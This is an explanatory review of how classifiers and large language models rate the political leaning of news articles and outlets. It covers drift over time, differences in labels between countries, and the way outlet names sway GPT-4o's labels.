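Programs that rate whole outlets can use information beyond the articles. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) combines an outlet's articles and Wikipedia page with three networks of websites. The first connects sites with overlapping audiences, using data from the web-traffic service Alexa. The second uses hyperlinks between sites. For the third, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 to name five sites similar to each outlet.

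A graph neural network turns each of these networks into vectors. It starts with a vector for every site and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of connected sites, so outlets with similar connections end up with similar vectors. Another program combines these vectors with those from the texts and predicts the rating Media Bias/Fact Check gives the outlet.

The researchers tested the method on an older list of 475 outlets with three classes and a newer one of 2,550 outlets with five. These are the macro-F1 scores on outlets whose ratings were not used in training:

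| Information | Older list | Newer list |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| Hyperlinks | 41.5 | 31.2 |
| Audience overlap | 60.5 | 40.4 |
| Wikipedia page | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| Articles | 76.2 | 71.7 |
| Articles and Wikipedia page | 81.5 | 72.4 |
| All five kinds | 97.6 | 78.0 |

Articles were the most useful single kind of information on both lists. Audience data were much less useful alone but seem to have helped when combined with other information. Using information about the outlet is reasonable here because the program has to predict the outlet's rating.

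The score of 97.6 is doubtful because the accuracy and average distance published with it cannot come from the same predictions. The accuracy is also 97.6%, so 2.4% of the outlets were misclassified. On a three-point scale, a prediction can be at most two steps from the rating, so the average distance could be no more than 0.048, but the published distance is 0.098. The best combination without this problem had a macro-F1 of 95.5. Its accuracy corresponds to 43 correct predictions out of 45, so one more mistake would have lowered it by about two points.

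The researchers split the outlets into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, and kept articles about the same event from appearing in different sets. This split is stricter than in most article datasets, but the test outlets are already in the networks when the program calculates the vectors, and only their ratings are missing. The test therefore shows how well the method rates established websites that nobody has rated yet.

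A new website would be harder to rate, because it would have few visitors, few links from other sites and probably no Wikipedia page. Even in this test, the program apparently skipped some outlets because it lacked the necessary data. The older list has 49 test outlets, but the published accuracies are consistent with totals of 47 outlets for audience data and 45 for hyperlinks. The audience network also consists of 44 separate pieces, and an outlet in a small piece has few neighbours that the program could use to infer its leaning.

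## Does a classifier still work in another year or another country?

A classifier can fail even on outlets from its own training data once enough time has passed. In experiments from 2021, classifiers that identified a politician's party from a tweet did no better than chance on tweets from five years later. Researchers have rarely run such tests on the leaning of news articles. Left and right also mean different things in different countries, so a classifier that handled a new country's language perfectly could still give the wrong label.

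### What changes as the years pass

The most obvious change is that new subjects and names enter the news. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tracked word fragments in comments from five political forums on Reddit. The last fragment of "Kavanaugh" never appeared as part of a name in their 2017 test samples. In September 2018, when the Senate held hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, it appeared in 107 of 5,000 comments. After December 2018 it appeared at most nine times a month. A classifier trained on text from 2017 would have no examples of how either side wrote about Kavanaugh, and one trained on text from September 2018 would learn patterns that were useful for a few months.

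Old events can mislead a classifier when the training data contains few articles about them. Aksenov, Bourgonje and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained Classification of Political Bias in German News*, removed every article from before 2018 for this reason. If the only article about an event in 2015 came from a far-right outlet, the classifier could learn to associate that event with the far right. Most of the remaining articles were from 2020, and about 40% of them concerned COVID-19, so a classifier trained on them may work poorly on news from other years.

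An outlet's political leaning can also change. In October 2025, the new owner of the American broadcaster CBS News made Bari Weiss its editor in chief, partly to appeal to viewers on the right, according to OPB's *Bari Weiss joins CBS with a mandate for ‘balanced and fact-based’ news* (2025). In December, Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2025) announced that CBS News had moved from "Left-Center" to "Right-Center", skipping the category between them. It cited the new leadership and a town hall hosted by Weiss, but found that the straight news was still factual.

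The other rating organisations did not find this shift:

| Organisation | Rating of CBS News after the change of editor |
|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | From Left-Center to Right-Center |
| AllSides | Still Lean Left, from −1.5 to −1.69 |
| Ad Fontes Media | Website still near the middle |

AllSides' *CBS News (Online)* bases its result on a survey of 382 people (−1.52), a panel review (−1.92) and an older review from 2024. In *New Flagship Media Bias Chart Features 137 Web, Podcast and TV/Video Sources* (2026), Ad Fontes Media was still sampling new material from CBS. Media Bias/Fact Check's page on CBS News kept the Right-Center rating in its April 2026 update. All three organisations may have described their material correctly, since Media Bias/Fact Check gave weight to prime-time programmes and the other two results concern online news. But a dataset that used Media Bias/Fact Check's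 labels would mark a CBS report on a court ruling "left" in November 2025 and an equally balanced one "right" in January 2026.

Finally, the meaning of left and right can change while the text stays the same. Ad Fontes Media ties its scale to the current positions of elected officials. A column against tariffs would have agreed with Republican Party leaders in 2012 but contradicted the Republican president in 2025, after he imposed tariffs on most imports. The opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal* may be another example. In August 2025, 543 participants in an AllSides survey rated them Lean Left on average, while a panel in November rated them Lean Right and described them as pro-free-market, establishment conservative and anti-populist. AllSides (2025) suggests that people further to the right may see establishment conservatism as centrist or even left-leaning, though one survey can't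 show that this view is new.

A dataset's joint distribution of texts and labels makes the difference between these changes clearer:

$$P(\text{text}, \text{label}) = P(\text{text}) \times P(\text{label} \mid \text{text})$$

New subjects change the first factor. A change in the meaning of "right" changes the second, because the same text should now get a different label. The classifier then needs new labels even for old articles. When articles are labeled by outlet, a change in an outlet's political position can also affect the second factor, because the outlet's newsletter notice now appears with a different label.

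A rating organisation may find it hard to tell whether an outlet or the scale has moved. AllSides' *Has the Age of Trump Artificially Moved Media Bias Ratings to the Left?* raises this problem for the organisation's own ratings. AllSides thinks CNN's coverage probably did change after the broadcaster's public conflict with Trump, and notes that CNN's website began to display opinion pieces more prominently. A better test would mix old and new articles, remove the dates, and give them to the same raters. If the raters place the new articles further left than the old ones, the outlet has moved. If the old articles get a different rating than they did when they were new, the scale has moved, or at least the raters' idea of it.

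### Which year's rating should an article get?

AllSides has revised the ratings of many large outlets, and more of them have moved left than right. Whether a revision matters to a classifier depends on its classes. Many datasets merge Left with Lean Left and Right with Lean Right, so only a move into or out of the centre, or across it, changes the label:

| Outlet | AllSides ratings | New label with three classes? |
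|---|---|---|
| CNN (online) | Center in 2017, Left from 2020 to 2022, then Lean Left | Yes |
| Fox News (online) | Right, Lean Right from 2017, Right again from 2021 | No |
| CNBC | Center, then Lean Left from 2025 | Yes |
| *Daily Mail* | Right, then Lean Right from 2025 | No |
| Associated Press | Lean Left, then Left | No |

If a researcher applied CNN's current rating to its whole archive, articles from 2017 would count as left-leaning, although AllSides rated the outlet Center at the time. Using the rating from the day each article was published avoids this, but a rating can change long after the evidence does. AllSides' 2023 survey placed CNBC in Lean Left, but AllSides kept it in Center until a new survey and a review by a small panel in 2025. The date of that revision is therefore weak evidence of when, or whether, CNBC's articles changed.

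An outlet can also change its own archive. Ad Fontes Media reports that the bias score of *The Epoch Times* improved by eight points between 2019 and January 2026, and that its reliability score rose by more than ten. One of the biggest reasons was that the site had replaced dozens of old, unreliable articles with short editors' notes. A dataset downloaded in 2020 could still contain the deleted articles, so the newer rating would not describe it. According to its *Certified Reliable News Sources*, Ad Fontes Media generally updates its ratings of popular outlets most often, so the label of a little-read site is more likely to be out of date.

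Revisions to ratings also make change harder to measure. In *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025), AllSides compared articles on the news aggregator NewsBreak with those from 2023, when 80% came from left-rated outlets. It found a 20% decline in articles from the left and a 13% gain on the right, but it warns that its ratings had changed in between and that it had rated more outlets. Using one fixed list of ratings for both years would remove the effect of the revisions, but not of real changes at the outlets.

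### Training on one period and testing on another

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured how much classifiers lose with time. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on texts from one period and tested it on texts from several periods. They kept the amount of training data the same and averaged five runs. Two of their eight tasks are close to political leaning. In one, the classifier had to identify an American politician's party from a single tweet. In the other, it had to decide whether an article came from Fox News, *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post*. These are the macro-F1 scores:

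| Task | Training period | Earlier test texts | Later test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2015 | 91.4 (2015) | 48.4 (2020) |
| Party | 2020 | 45.8 (2015) | 78.0 (2020) |
| Outlet | 2009–10 | 94.1 (2009–10) | 52.4 (2015–16) |
| Outlet | 2015–16 | 71.3 (2009–10) | 88.2 (2015–16) |

It is best to compare rows within the same column, because they use the same test articles. On articles from 2015–16, a classifier trained on that period identified the outlet with a score of 88.2, while one trained on articles from six years earlier scored 52.4. Guessing would score 33. The classifier trained on 2015–16 articles also did worse on the older ones.

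The party classifier's score of 48.4 is no better than chance, since a coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 49 when one party has twice as many tweets as the other. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020, but the reversal cannot by itself explain the low score. A classifier that recognised 92% of each party's tweets would score about 91 at either ratio, so this one must have become much worse at recognising the tweets of at least one party.

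To compare tasks, Luu and colleagues calculated how many points a classifier loses per year. Let *S*<sub>t′→t</sub> be the score of a classifier trained on period *t*′ and tested on period *t*. They defined

$$D(t' \to t) = -(S_{t' \to t} - S_{t \to t}) \times \text{sign}(t' - t)$$

*D* is negative when the training data is older than the test data and positive when it is newer, so a steady loss in both directions forms one straight line instead of a V, and the slope of that line is the yearly loss. For example, training on tweets from 2020 instead of 2015 lowers the score on the 2015 test by 45.6 points, or about nine points a year. Averaged over all test periods, the loss was 7.7 points a year for predicting party and 5.5 for predicting outlet, but only 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review.

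The result for outlets suggests that classifiers trained with distant supervision could lose accuracy over time. If much of their accuracy comes from recognising the outlet, that part should disappear as websites change their templates and newsrooms change their habits. Accuracy based on political content might last longer. In another task, a classifier that identified which aspect of an issue a news article emphasised lost only about one point a year. But its scores were low from the start, so they had less room to fall. On articles from 2015–16, it scored 33.4 when trained on data from the same period and 26.0 when trained on data from 2009–10.

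Röttger and Pierrehumbert found a slower decline on Reddit. Their BERT-based classifier predicted which of five political forums a comment came from. The forums included ones for Trump's supporters, libertarians and the far left. They trained a separate version on each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020 and compared each with a version trained on comments from all months. On comments from December 2019, the version trained on that month scored 3.0% higher than the all-months version, and the version trained on April 2017 scored 8.3% lower. The typical macro-F1 was only about 43 (guessing gives 20), so the gap between the two single-month versions is roughly five points over 32 months.

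They also report that the classifiers did better on past months than on future ones. This would matter in practice, because a deployed classifier is used on articles published after its training data. Their statistical test covers all 36 months, but the nine months in their published table slightly favor the opposite conclusion. In 22 of the 36 pairs of months in the table, training on the earlier month and testing on the later one gave better results than the reverse. The table shows much more clearly that the loss grows with distance in time than that past and future months differ.

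One remedy that needs no new labels would be to continue a model's pre-training on recent text, so that it at least learns the new names. Röttger and Pierrehumbert gave BERT a million news comments from the same month as the test. Its average score was 46.1, compared with 46.0 when the comments came from all months. Luu and colleagues also saw little benefit. Further pre-training on tweets from 2020 raised the old party classifier's score on that year from 48.4 to 50.8, while training on labelled tweets from 2020 gave 78.0.

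Unlabelled text probably helps so little because all sides discuss the same events. When Trump dismissed Rex Tillerson as secretary of state in March 2018, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson, and a user of the pro-Trump forum insulted him as a "globalist". Further pre-training can teach a model that "Tillerson" is a likely name in that month's comments. To classify the comments, the model also needs labelled examples that show which side sympathised with him and which side insulted him.

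Direct evidence about news leaning is scarce. Party, outlet and forum are only proxies for leaning, and both experiments used models that are now small and old. Liu and colleagues trained on older AllSides articles and tested on newer ones, but measuring how much the time gap reduced performance would require a second classifier trained on articles from the test period. The most useful experiment would train a separate classifier on each earlier year and test them all on the same recent articles, with article-level labels. It should report results for familiar and unfamiliar outlets separately, since outlet cues and political vocabulary may become outdated at different rates.

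### One article, two labels

A newspaper column supporting tax-funded health care that is free for every patient would reveal little about which side its writer supports in Britain, where both Labour and the Conservatives promise to keep the National Health Service on that basis. In the United States, some Democrats in Congress want a comparable system and Republicans oppose it. An analyst who judged each outlet by its own country's politics, as Ad Fontes Media now does, would score the column near zero in a British newspaper and well to the left in an American one.

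The same article, in the same language, could correctly have different labels in two countries. A classifier that receives only the text has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong for at least one. A larger model or better training wouldn't help unless the classifier also had information about which country's scale to apply. Current training data would rarely provide this, because collections such as Volf and Simko's cover only American politics.

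### Countries with more than two sides

Germany has six large parties, and Schneider and colleagues argue that translating English datasets is not enough to cover its politics. They built a German scale from the parties' own answers to an official voting guide. For two parties, *P* counts the questions on which one was neutral and the other was not, *O* the questions on which they gave opposite answers, and *T* all the questions that both answered. The distance between them is

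$$d = \frac{0.5P + O}{T}$$

The Greens are 0.208 from Die Linke, the most left-wing party, and 0.547 from the liberal FDP. The researchers arranged the parties on a semicircle, with Die Linke at −90 degrees, the FDP at 0 and the right-wing AfD at 90. The Greens' position follows from the two distances:

$$-90° \times \frac{0.547}{0.208 + 0.547} = -65.2°$$

The Social Democrats are at −53.9 degrees and the conservative CDU/CSU at 37.9. For a new text, each party pulls the result towards its own position with a force equal to the classifier's estimated probability that the party would agree with the text. Dividing the final angle by 90 gives a score between −1 and +1. A sentence calling for good daycare, all-day schools and flexible working hours scored −0.33, because the classifier's estimated probabilities of agreement were highest for the FDP, the Greens and the Social Democrats.

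This scale suits German politics better than a translated American one, but it still has only one dimension. Schneider and colleagues list as typical demands an end to weapons exports at the left end and an end to weapons deliveries to Ukraine at the right end. Suppose a text against sending weapons abroad got a probability of 0.5 for Die Linke, 0.5 for the AfD, 0.05 for the FDP and zero for the rest. The two outer parties pull in exactly opposite directions and cancel out, so the FDP's 0.05 decides the result. The text would score 0, the middle of the scale, even though hardly anyone in the middle supports its position.

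Schneider and colleagues' lowest published error on German newspapers, 0.172, is slightly too optimistic because they adjusted the parties' positions to fit the ratings of those same newspapers. The error without this adjustment, 0.185, is a better estimate for other newspapers.

### Disputes over nation, religion and the state

Some political conflicts have little to do with left and right. Catalan politics is divided over independence from Spain, with left-wing and right-wing parties on both sides. A newspaper's position on independence therefore doesn't determine its place on a left-right scale, and a classifier with two classes can't record both. Religious disputes raise the same problem. A party might want both religious law in family courts and generous state pensions, and an American classifier would have to put it in one class.

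The problem also occurs in the United States. When AllSides reviewed CBS News, its panel saw no significant shift to the left or right, but AllSides reports that some members noticed hints of a more pro-Israel line. That change could matter a great deal to readers without changing the rating.

Several projects outside the West have replaced the left-right scale. Aksenov and colleagues report that Gangula, Duggenpudi and Mamidi labelled 1,329 articles in Telugu, a language of southern India, with the region's five main parties, without placing the parties on a spectrum. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) labels Bangla news by its stance towards the government. Most of the language models it tested recognised criticism of the government well, but did much worse on neutral articles and tended to misclassify ambiguous ones as supportive.

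Labels for whether an article supports or criticizes the government fit the local conflict better, but they can become wrong as soon as the government changes. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh fell in August 2024, so an article attacking her party was critical of the government in July but not in September. A label that names the party, like those in the Telugu dataset, would have stayed correct.

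Outlet-level labels are no more accurate when the classes are Israeli and Palestinian perspectives. *Lessons Learned from Applying off-the-shelf BERT* (2020) describes a classifier meant to determine which of the two a European or American article reflects. Its 25,000 training articles came from Israeli and Arab media and were labelled according to their outlet. One article from *The Times of Israel*, headlined "Top US official pans Israeli criticism of Kerry", is therefore labelled as Israeli perspective, although the headline is about an American rejecting Israeli complaints.

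Putting outlets from very different countries on one scale can be even harder to justify. The newspapers considered for the test in *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers* (2024) include China's *People's Daily*, *El País* and *Le Figaro*. The *People's Daily* is the newspaper of a communist party, which suggests it is on the left, but it also defends the established order, which many people would call conservative.

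### Classifiers on foreign newspapers

España-Bonet (2023), in *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media*, ran one of the broadest tests across languages. She collected articles from 47 American, 12 German, 38 Spanish and 19 Catalan newspapers and labelled each article "left" or "right" according to its outlet, with no centre class. She removed headers, footers and other repeated text, and kept only articles on subjects likely to be political. She then trained four classifiers using XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa pre-trained on 100 languages: one each on the American, German and Spanish articles, and one on all three sets together.

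On new articles from familiar newspapers, every classifier was more than 95% accurate, and the German one was best, at 99.2%. España-Bonet then tested them on one unfamiliar left-wing newspaper and one unfamiliar right-wing newspaper per country or region. The table shows how many of each newspaper's articles the classifier labelled "right":

| Training articles | Test newspapers | Left-wing newspaper | Right-wing newspaper | Difference |
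|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 18% | 89% | 71 points |
| Spanish | Spanish | 45% | 88% | 43 points |
| German | German | 13% | 29% | 16 points |
| American | German | 33% | 58% | 25 points |
| All three | German | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| American | Catalan | 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| All three | Catalan | 35% | 87% | 52 points |

The German classifier labelled most of the right-wing *Preußische Allgemeine Zeitung* "left", although it had scored 99.2% on familiar newspapers. The American classifier separated the two German newspapers somewhat better, even though it was trained on no German articles. España-Bonet attributes the German classifier's weaker result to the small number of German newspapers in its training data, which offered too little variety. With only two test newspapers per language, though, one unusual newspaper can determine the result.

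Classifiers that were highly accurate on familiar newspapers also disagreed with each other on new articles. España-Bonet had ChatGPT write 101 English newspaper articles in August 2023. The classifier trained on American articles labelled 54% of them "left", and the one trained on all three collections labelled 85% "left". On familiar English newspapers, the two had differed by one percentage point.

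### Is the language the problem, or the label?

A classifier may fail abroad because what it learned doesn't transfer to the new language, or because the distinction it learned between left and right doesn't apply there. The classifier trained on all three collections seems to have had the first problem in German. It labelled exactly the same share of articles from both newspapers "right", and España-Bonet concludes that it responded mainly to the language. More varied German training articles might correct that.

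The Catalan results are harder to interpret. The American classifier labelled nearly everything in Catalan "left", while the one whose training data included Spanish articles separated the newspapers well. España-Bonet attributes this to the close relationship between Spanish and Catalan. But the Spanish articles also came from the same country and covered the same politicians, parties and disputes, which could also explain the improvement.

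Two further tests could separate the explanations:

| Test | What stays the same | What a loss of accuracy would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Translate American articles into Catalan and keep their labels | Politics and labels | The classifier doesn't work well in Catalan, or the translation lost something |
| Run an American classifier on British articles labelled by British raters | Language, apart from national vocabulary | The classifier's idea of left and right, or its knowledge of the issues, doesn't fit Britain |

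The second test should include articles like the column on health care, which belong to different classes in the two countries. Otherwise, an American classifier could do well by getting the easy cases right, such as attacks on trade unions or praise for higher taxes on the rich.

National labels avoid the second problem, but the difficulties with unfamiliar outlets remain. The ratings by DPG Media's subscribers used a Dutch scale and were still a poor guide to individual articles. Aksenov and colleagues used a survey in which 1,065 people rated 40 German outlets, and sorted the outlets into five classes from far left to far right. In early experiments, their classifiers quickly learned to recognise outlets, so they tested only on outlets absent from the training data.

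| Task | Best macro-F1 | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 43 | 10 |
| Extreme or not extreme | 79 | 45 |

The five-class result was well above the baseline but still poor. The centre class was the hardest to classify, with an F1 of 27. BERT did no better than methods based on word counts.

A translated American dataset would lack some of the words that BERT weighted most heavily in far-right articles, such as "Willkommenskultur", a welcoming attitude towards immigrants that the far right often mocks, and "Gutmenschen", a scornful term for people who try to be politically correct. Aksenov and colleagues caution that such weights do not prove which words decided the prediction. The score of 79 is also less reliable than it looks, because all 886 extreme articles in the test came from just two outlets, one on the far left and one on the far right.

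## Do large language models avoid these problems?

Large language models avoid only some of these problems. They can label an article without training on outlet-level labels, which can teach a classifier to associate a newsletter notice with a particular leaning. But they have learned the reputations of well-known outlets from other text, and naming the outlet can change the label they give an article. In a test of only 50 articles with the outlet's name hidden, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

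### Labelling from instructions

A large language model takes a prompt containing instructions and an article, and calculates how probable each possible answer is. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), for example, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro only the text and required one of those three labels on a single line. This is called zero-shot classification, while few-shot classification adds a few labelled examples to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights.

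A prompt can't train the model to rely on outlet cues. Examples in the prompt with outlet-level labels could still cause errors, but a dozen are too few for the model to learn the stock phrases of 73 outlets.

Pre-training is a different matter, because the text it uses probably includes descriptions of Fox News, arguments about its politics and even the published rating lists. A model could use this knowledge when the prompt doesn't name the outlet, if the article's wording gives the outlet away. If *o* stands for the possible outlets, then

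$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{right} \mid \text{text}, o)$$

Suppose a model gives a neutral report a 70% probability of being right-leaning if it comes from Fox News and 10% if it comes from anywhere else. If the outlet's name is hidden and the text suggests a 5% chance that it is Fox News, the overall probability is 13%. A phrase typical of Fox News might raise that chance to 50%, and the overall probability to 40%. Naming Fox News in the prompt raises it to 70%. The model need not calculate this explicitly, but the example shows why hiding the name reduces the outlet's influence without necessarily removing it.

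### Naming the outlet

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, measured how much the outlet's name changes a model's answers. They used three datasets with very different labels:

| Dataset | Test items | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,000 political videos | Politics of the Twitter users who share the content |
| Ad Fontes Media | 1,000 articles | Analysts' score for the article, with cut-offs at −14 and +14 |
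| AllSides | 1,300 articles | Mostly the outlet's rating |

For each test item, the researchers chose up to 12 labelled examples that together covered its subject. If the new title has *n* tokens with vectors *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *Z* is a set of examples whose tokens have vectors *z<sub>j</sub>*, the coverage is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z \in Z}\ \max_j\ x_i \cdot z_j$$

The method finds the closest match for each token in any of the examples. For a title about a COVID-19 video that Trump had tweeted and that Facebook and Twitter had banned, it chose examples about Trump, COVID-19 and the two platforms. The researchers also took equal numbers of liberal, neutral and conservative examples, so the model could infer little about the right label from the shared topic. With eight examples, the small open model Mistral was 61% accurate on YouTube videos when the examples were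 chosen this way, compared with 52% when they were chosen at random.

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three models tested. Its results depended heavily on whether the prompt named the outlet or channel:

| Information in the prompt | YouTube | Ad Fontes | AllSides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Outlet name | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Title and outlet name | 64% | 78% | 74% |
| Title and 12 examples | 69% | 74% | 55% |
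| Title, outlet name and 12 examples | 74% | 87% | 87% |

On the AllSides articles, GPT-4o scored 88% when given only the outlet's name and 74% when also given the title. The score probably fell because the labels follow the outlets, so when the title led GPT-4o to depart from an outlet's reputation, the test usually counted its answer as wrong.

Ad Fontes labels individual articles, yet the outlet's name was again more useful than the title. A title often gives little indication of an article's leaning. The test set also had equal numbers of each class, so about two thirds of its articles scored beyond −14 or +14. Strongly partisan sites are more likely to publish such articles than general newspapers are, which makes the outlet's name unusually informative.

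Haroon and colleagues separately examined items whose label differed from their outlet's leaning. These are the numbers that GPT-4o classified correctly:

| Items | Title | Outlet name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 neutral or conservative Ad Fontes articles from liberal outlets | 23 | 15 | 28 |
| 38 neutral or conservative videos from liberal outlets | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| 11 neutral or liberal videos from conservative outlets | 5 | 0 | 0 |

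(The paper gives the item counts for the two datasets the other way round, but its percentages only fit the counts shown here.)

When the outlet's name was added to the title, GPT-4o misclassified every video from conservative outlets that it had classified correctly from the title alone, though this result rests on only 11 videos. For liberal outlets, adding the name helped slightly. One reason the gain was small may be that the list of liberal outlets included the Associated Press, whose name GPT-4o probably associates with neutral reporting.

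The AllSides test set had 98 articles of this kind, all from liberal outlets, and GPT-4o classified every one correctly from the outlet's name alone. It could not have done so if the articles were exceptions to their outlets' reputations. The researchers had taken the outlets' leanings from AllSides' chart, so the articles may carry ratings from before AllSides moved outlets such as CNN out of the centre.

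The effect of the outlet's name is easiest to see in items with no political content. GPT-4o had instructions to label titles without ideological content as neutral, and it gave that label to a video called "The yule log Christmas tradition". When the prompt added that the video came from Fox News, GPT-4o changed the label to conservative. It also changed its label for a video titled "Top U.S. & World Headlines" from neutral to liberal when the prompt included the name of the left-wing channel Democracy Now!

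Changes like these can raise a classifier's score. The labels describe who shares the content, so 201 of the 408 news videos that a separate filter had marked as non-political still had a liberal or conservative label. Some of the 201 were political videos that the filter had missed, including one about the Republican governor Ron DeSantis. For the rest, GPT-4o could match the label by relying on the channel's reputation, and would be marked wrong for correctly answering "neutral".

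### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which news story had higher journalistic standards when the stories had the same meaning but different outlet names. Several models consistently favoured some outlets, whereas a model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about equally often. The larger models generally had stronger preferences.

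The researchers then gave the models real articles from AllSides on 3,855 events, with one article each from the left, centre and right per event, and had them choose one of the three. Swapping the outlet names among the articles noticeably changed the models' choices, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left or centre outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left and centre articles.

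These experiments measured which article a model preferred, not which leaning it assigned. They show that an outlet's name can change a model's judgement of the same text, but not how often it would change the label from "centre" to "right". A direct test would give a model the same article under several outlets' names and ask it to classify the article's leaning each time. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar design with authors instead of outlets, telling models that a text came from a particular language model or from a person of a stated nationality.

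### Rating an outlet from its web address

In *LLMs left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could rate the political leaning of news outlets from their web addresses alone. They gave the November 2023 version the addresses of 5,877 outlets and asked it to rate each on a seven-point scale, or to decline if it couldn't. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check.

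GPT-4 gave no rating for about two thirds of the outlets, so the correlation is presumably based on only the other 2,000 or so. Ratings were more often missing for little-known sites and for those that Media Bias/Fact Check placed in the centre. Leaving out centre outlets makes a high correlation more likely. The correlation was 0.64 among the least popular quarter of sites.

A high correlation also doesn't show that GPT-4 rated the outlets independently. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online, so GPT-4 could have learned them in pre-training. Its ratings didn't always match them, however. GPT-4 rated *The Economist* centre-right, while Media Bias/Fact Check rated it centre and both AllSides and Ad Fontes Media placed it slightly left of centre.

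A language model's knowledge of news outlets is useful for rating whole outlets but is a potential source of error when labelling single articles. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* used this knowledge to rate outlets by asking GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) a series of questions about each one and passing the answers to a separate classifier.

### The Media Bias Detector

*The Media Bias Detector*, a preprint by Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), describes a tool that hides the outlet from the model. The tool visits the home pages of 21 news outlets five times a day and labels the 20 most prominent articles on each. Before labelling, it removes advertisements, repeated text and mentions of the outlet that aren't part of the story. GPT-4o then writes a short analysis of the article's leaning and gives a score from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican).

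The score measures how far an article aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of either party. Because "concerns" are included, an article's topic can affect its score. Haider and colleagues report that GPT-4o tends to score articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic even when they neither endorse nor criticise a party.

For the preprint, three doctoral students in communication read 50 articles alongside GPT-4o's analyses and scores. The students agreed with the model's assessment of political leaning in 73% of cases and somewhat agreed in another 13%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the model's answer first could have influenced the students. One student noticed that GPT-4o had assigned a leaning to some articles that had nothing to do with politics.

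The version published in *Science Advances* in September 2026 replaced this with a better test. According to Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026), three doctoral students scored 50 articles independently, and the researchers compared every pair of raters:

| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| GPT-4o and a student | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.89 |

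This is good evidence that GPT-4o can judge leaning about as consistently as trained readers when it doesn't have the outlet's name. But the intervals are wide, and the correlations would probably be lower for everyday news. The sample had 10 articles from each of five bands, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, so extreme articles were much more common than on a typical home page.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each rating is the article's true slant plus an unrelated error of the same typical size, the correlation between two raters is

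$$r = \frac{\text{Var(slant)}}{\text{Var(slant)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

GPT-4o's scores for articles chosen this way would have a variance of about 11. With a correlation of 0.80, 8.8 of that would come from slant and 2.2 from error. If the slant of everyday articles had a variance of only 2.2, the same errors would reduce the correlation to 0.5. The students' agreement with one another would fall similarly, so GPT-4o could still match them, but its score for any single article would be less informative.

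GPT-4o's scores, averaged by outlet, were very close to the crowdsourced ratings by Budak and colleagues (*R*² = 0.98). This supports using the scores to compare outlets, but it isn't evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

### People and GPT-4o on the same 300 articles

*BiasLab* uses 300 political articles about events from 2016 to 2018, all from outlets rated left or right. Two crowdworkers judged each article on one five-point scale for its treatment of the Democratic Party and another for its treatment of the Republican Party. They saw the title and three excerpts, and could open the full text. If one worker chose the centre and the other chose a side, the article got that side's label.

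The result matched the outlet's label for 144 articles, or 48%. Another 72 articles were centre, 54 were on the opposite side from their outlet, and the workers disagreed about the remaining 30. The published precision and recall allow an approximate breakdown:

| | Left | Right | Centre or disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-rated outlets | 55 | 17 | 26 | 98 |
| Right-rated outlets | 38 | 89 | 75 | 202 |

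GPT-4o answered the same questions from the title and excerpts alone and matched the outlet's label for 59% of the articles. This does not show that it judged them better than the workers did. Always answering "right" would have matched 67%, since 202 of the 300 articles came from right-rated outlets. The workers also chose "centre" more often than GPT-4o did, and that answer could never match, even for a perfectly balanced report, because no outlet had a centre rating. When the workers chose a side, it matched the outlet's for 144 of 198 articles, or 73%.

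*BiasLab* also reports that both people and GPT-4o tended to misread subtly right-leaning articles as left-leaning. The table gives little support for this in the case of people, who put 19% of the articles from right-rated outlets on the left and 17% of those from left-rated outlets on the right. The first mistake was more frequent mainly because twice as many articles came from right-rated outlets. That imbalance could also explain why GPT-4o's most common error was labelling right articles as left.

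### Do the models have a slant of their own?

A language model could favour one side even without information about the outlet. One test is to change only the political target of a sentence, for example by replacing "Democrats" with "Republicans" in "Democrats blocked the bill". *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind, in which models assigned different tones to identical phrases depending on the target. If a model rates criticism of one party as harsher than the same criticism of the other, it would place equally critical articles at different distances from the political centre.

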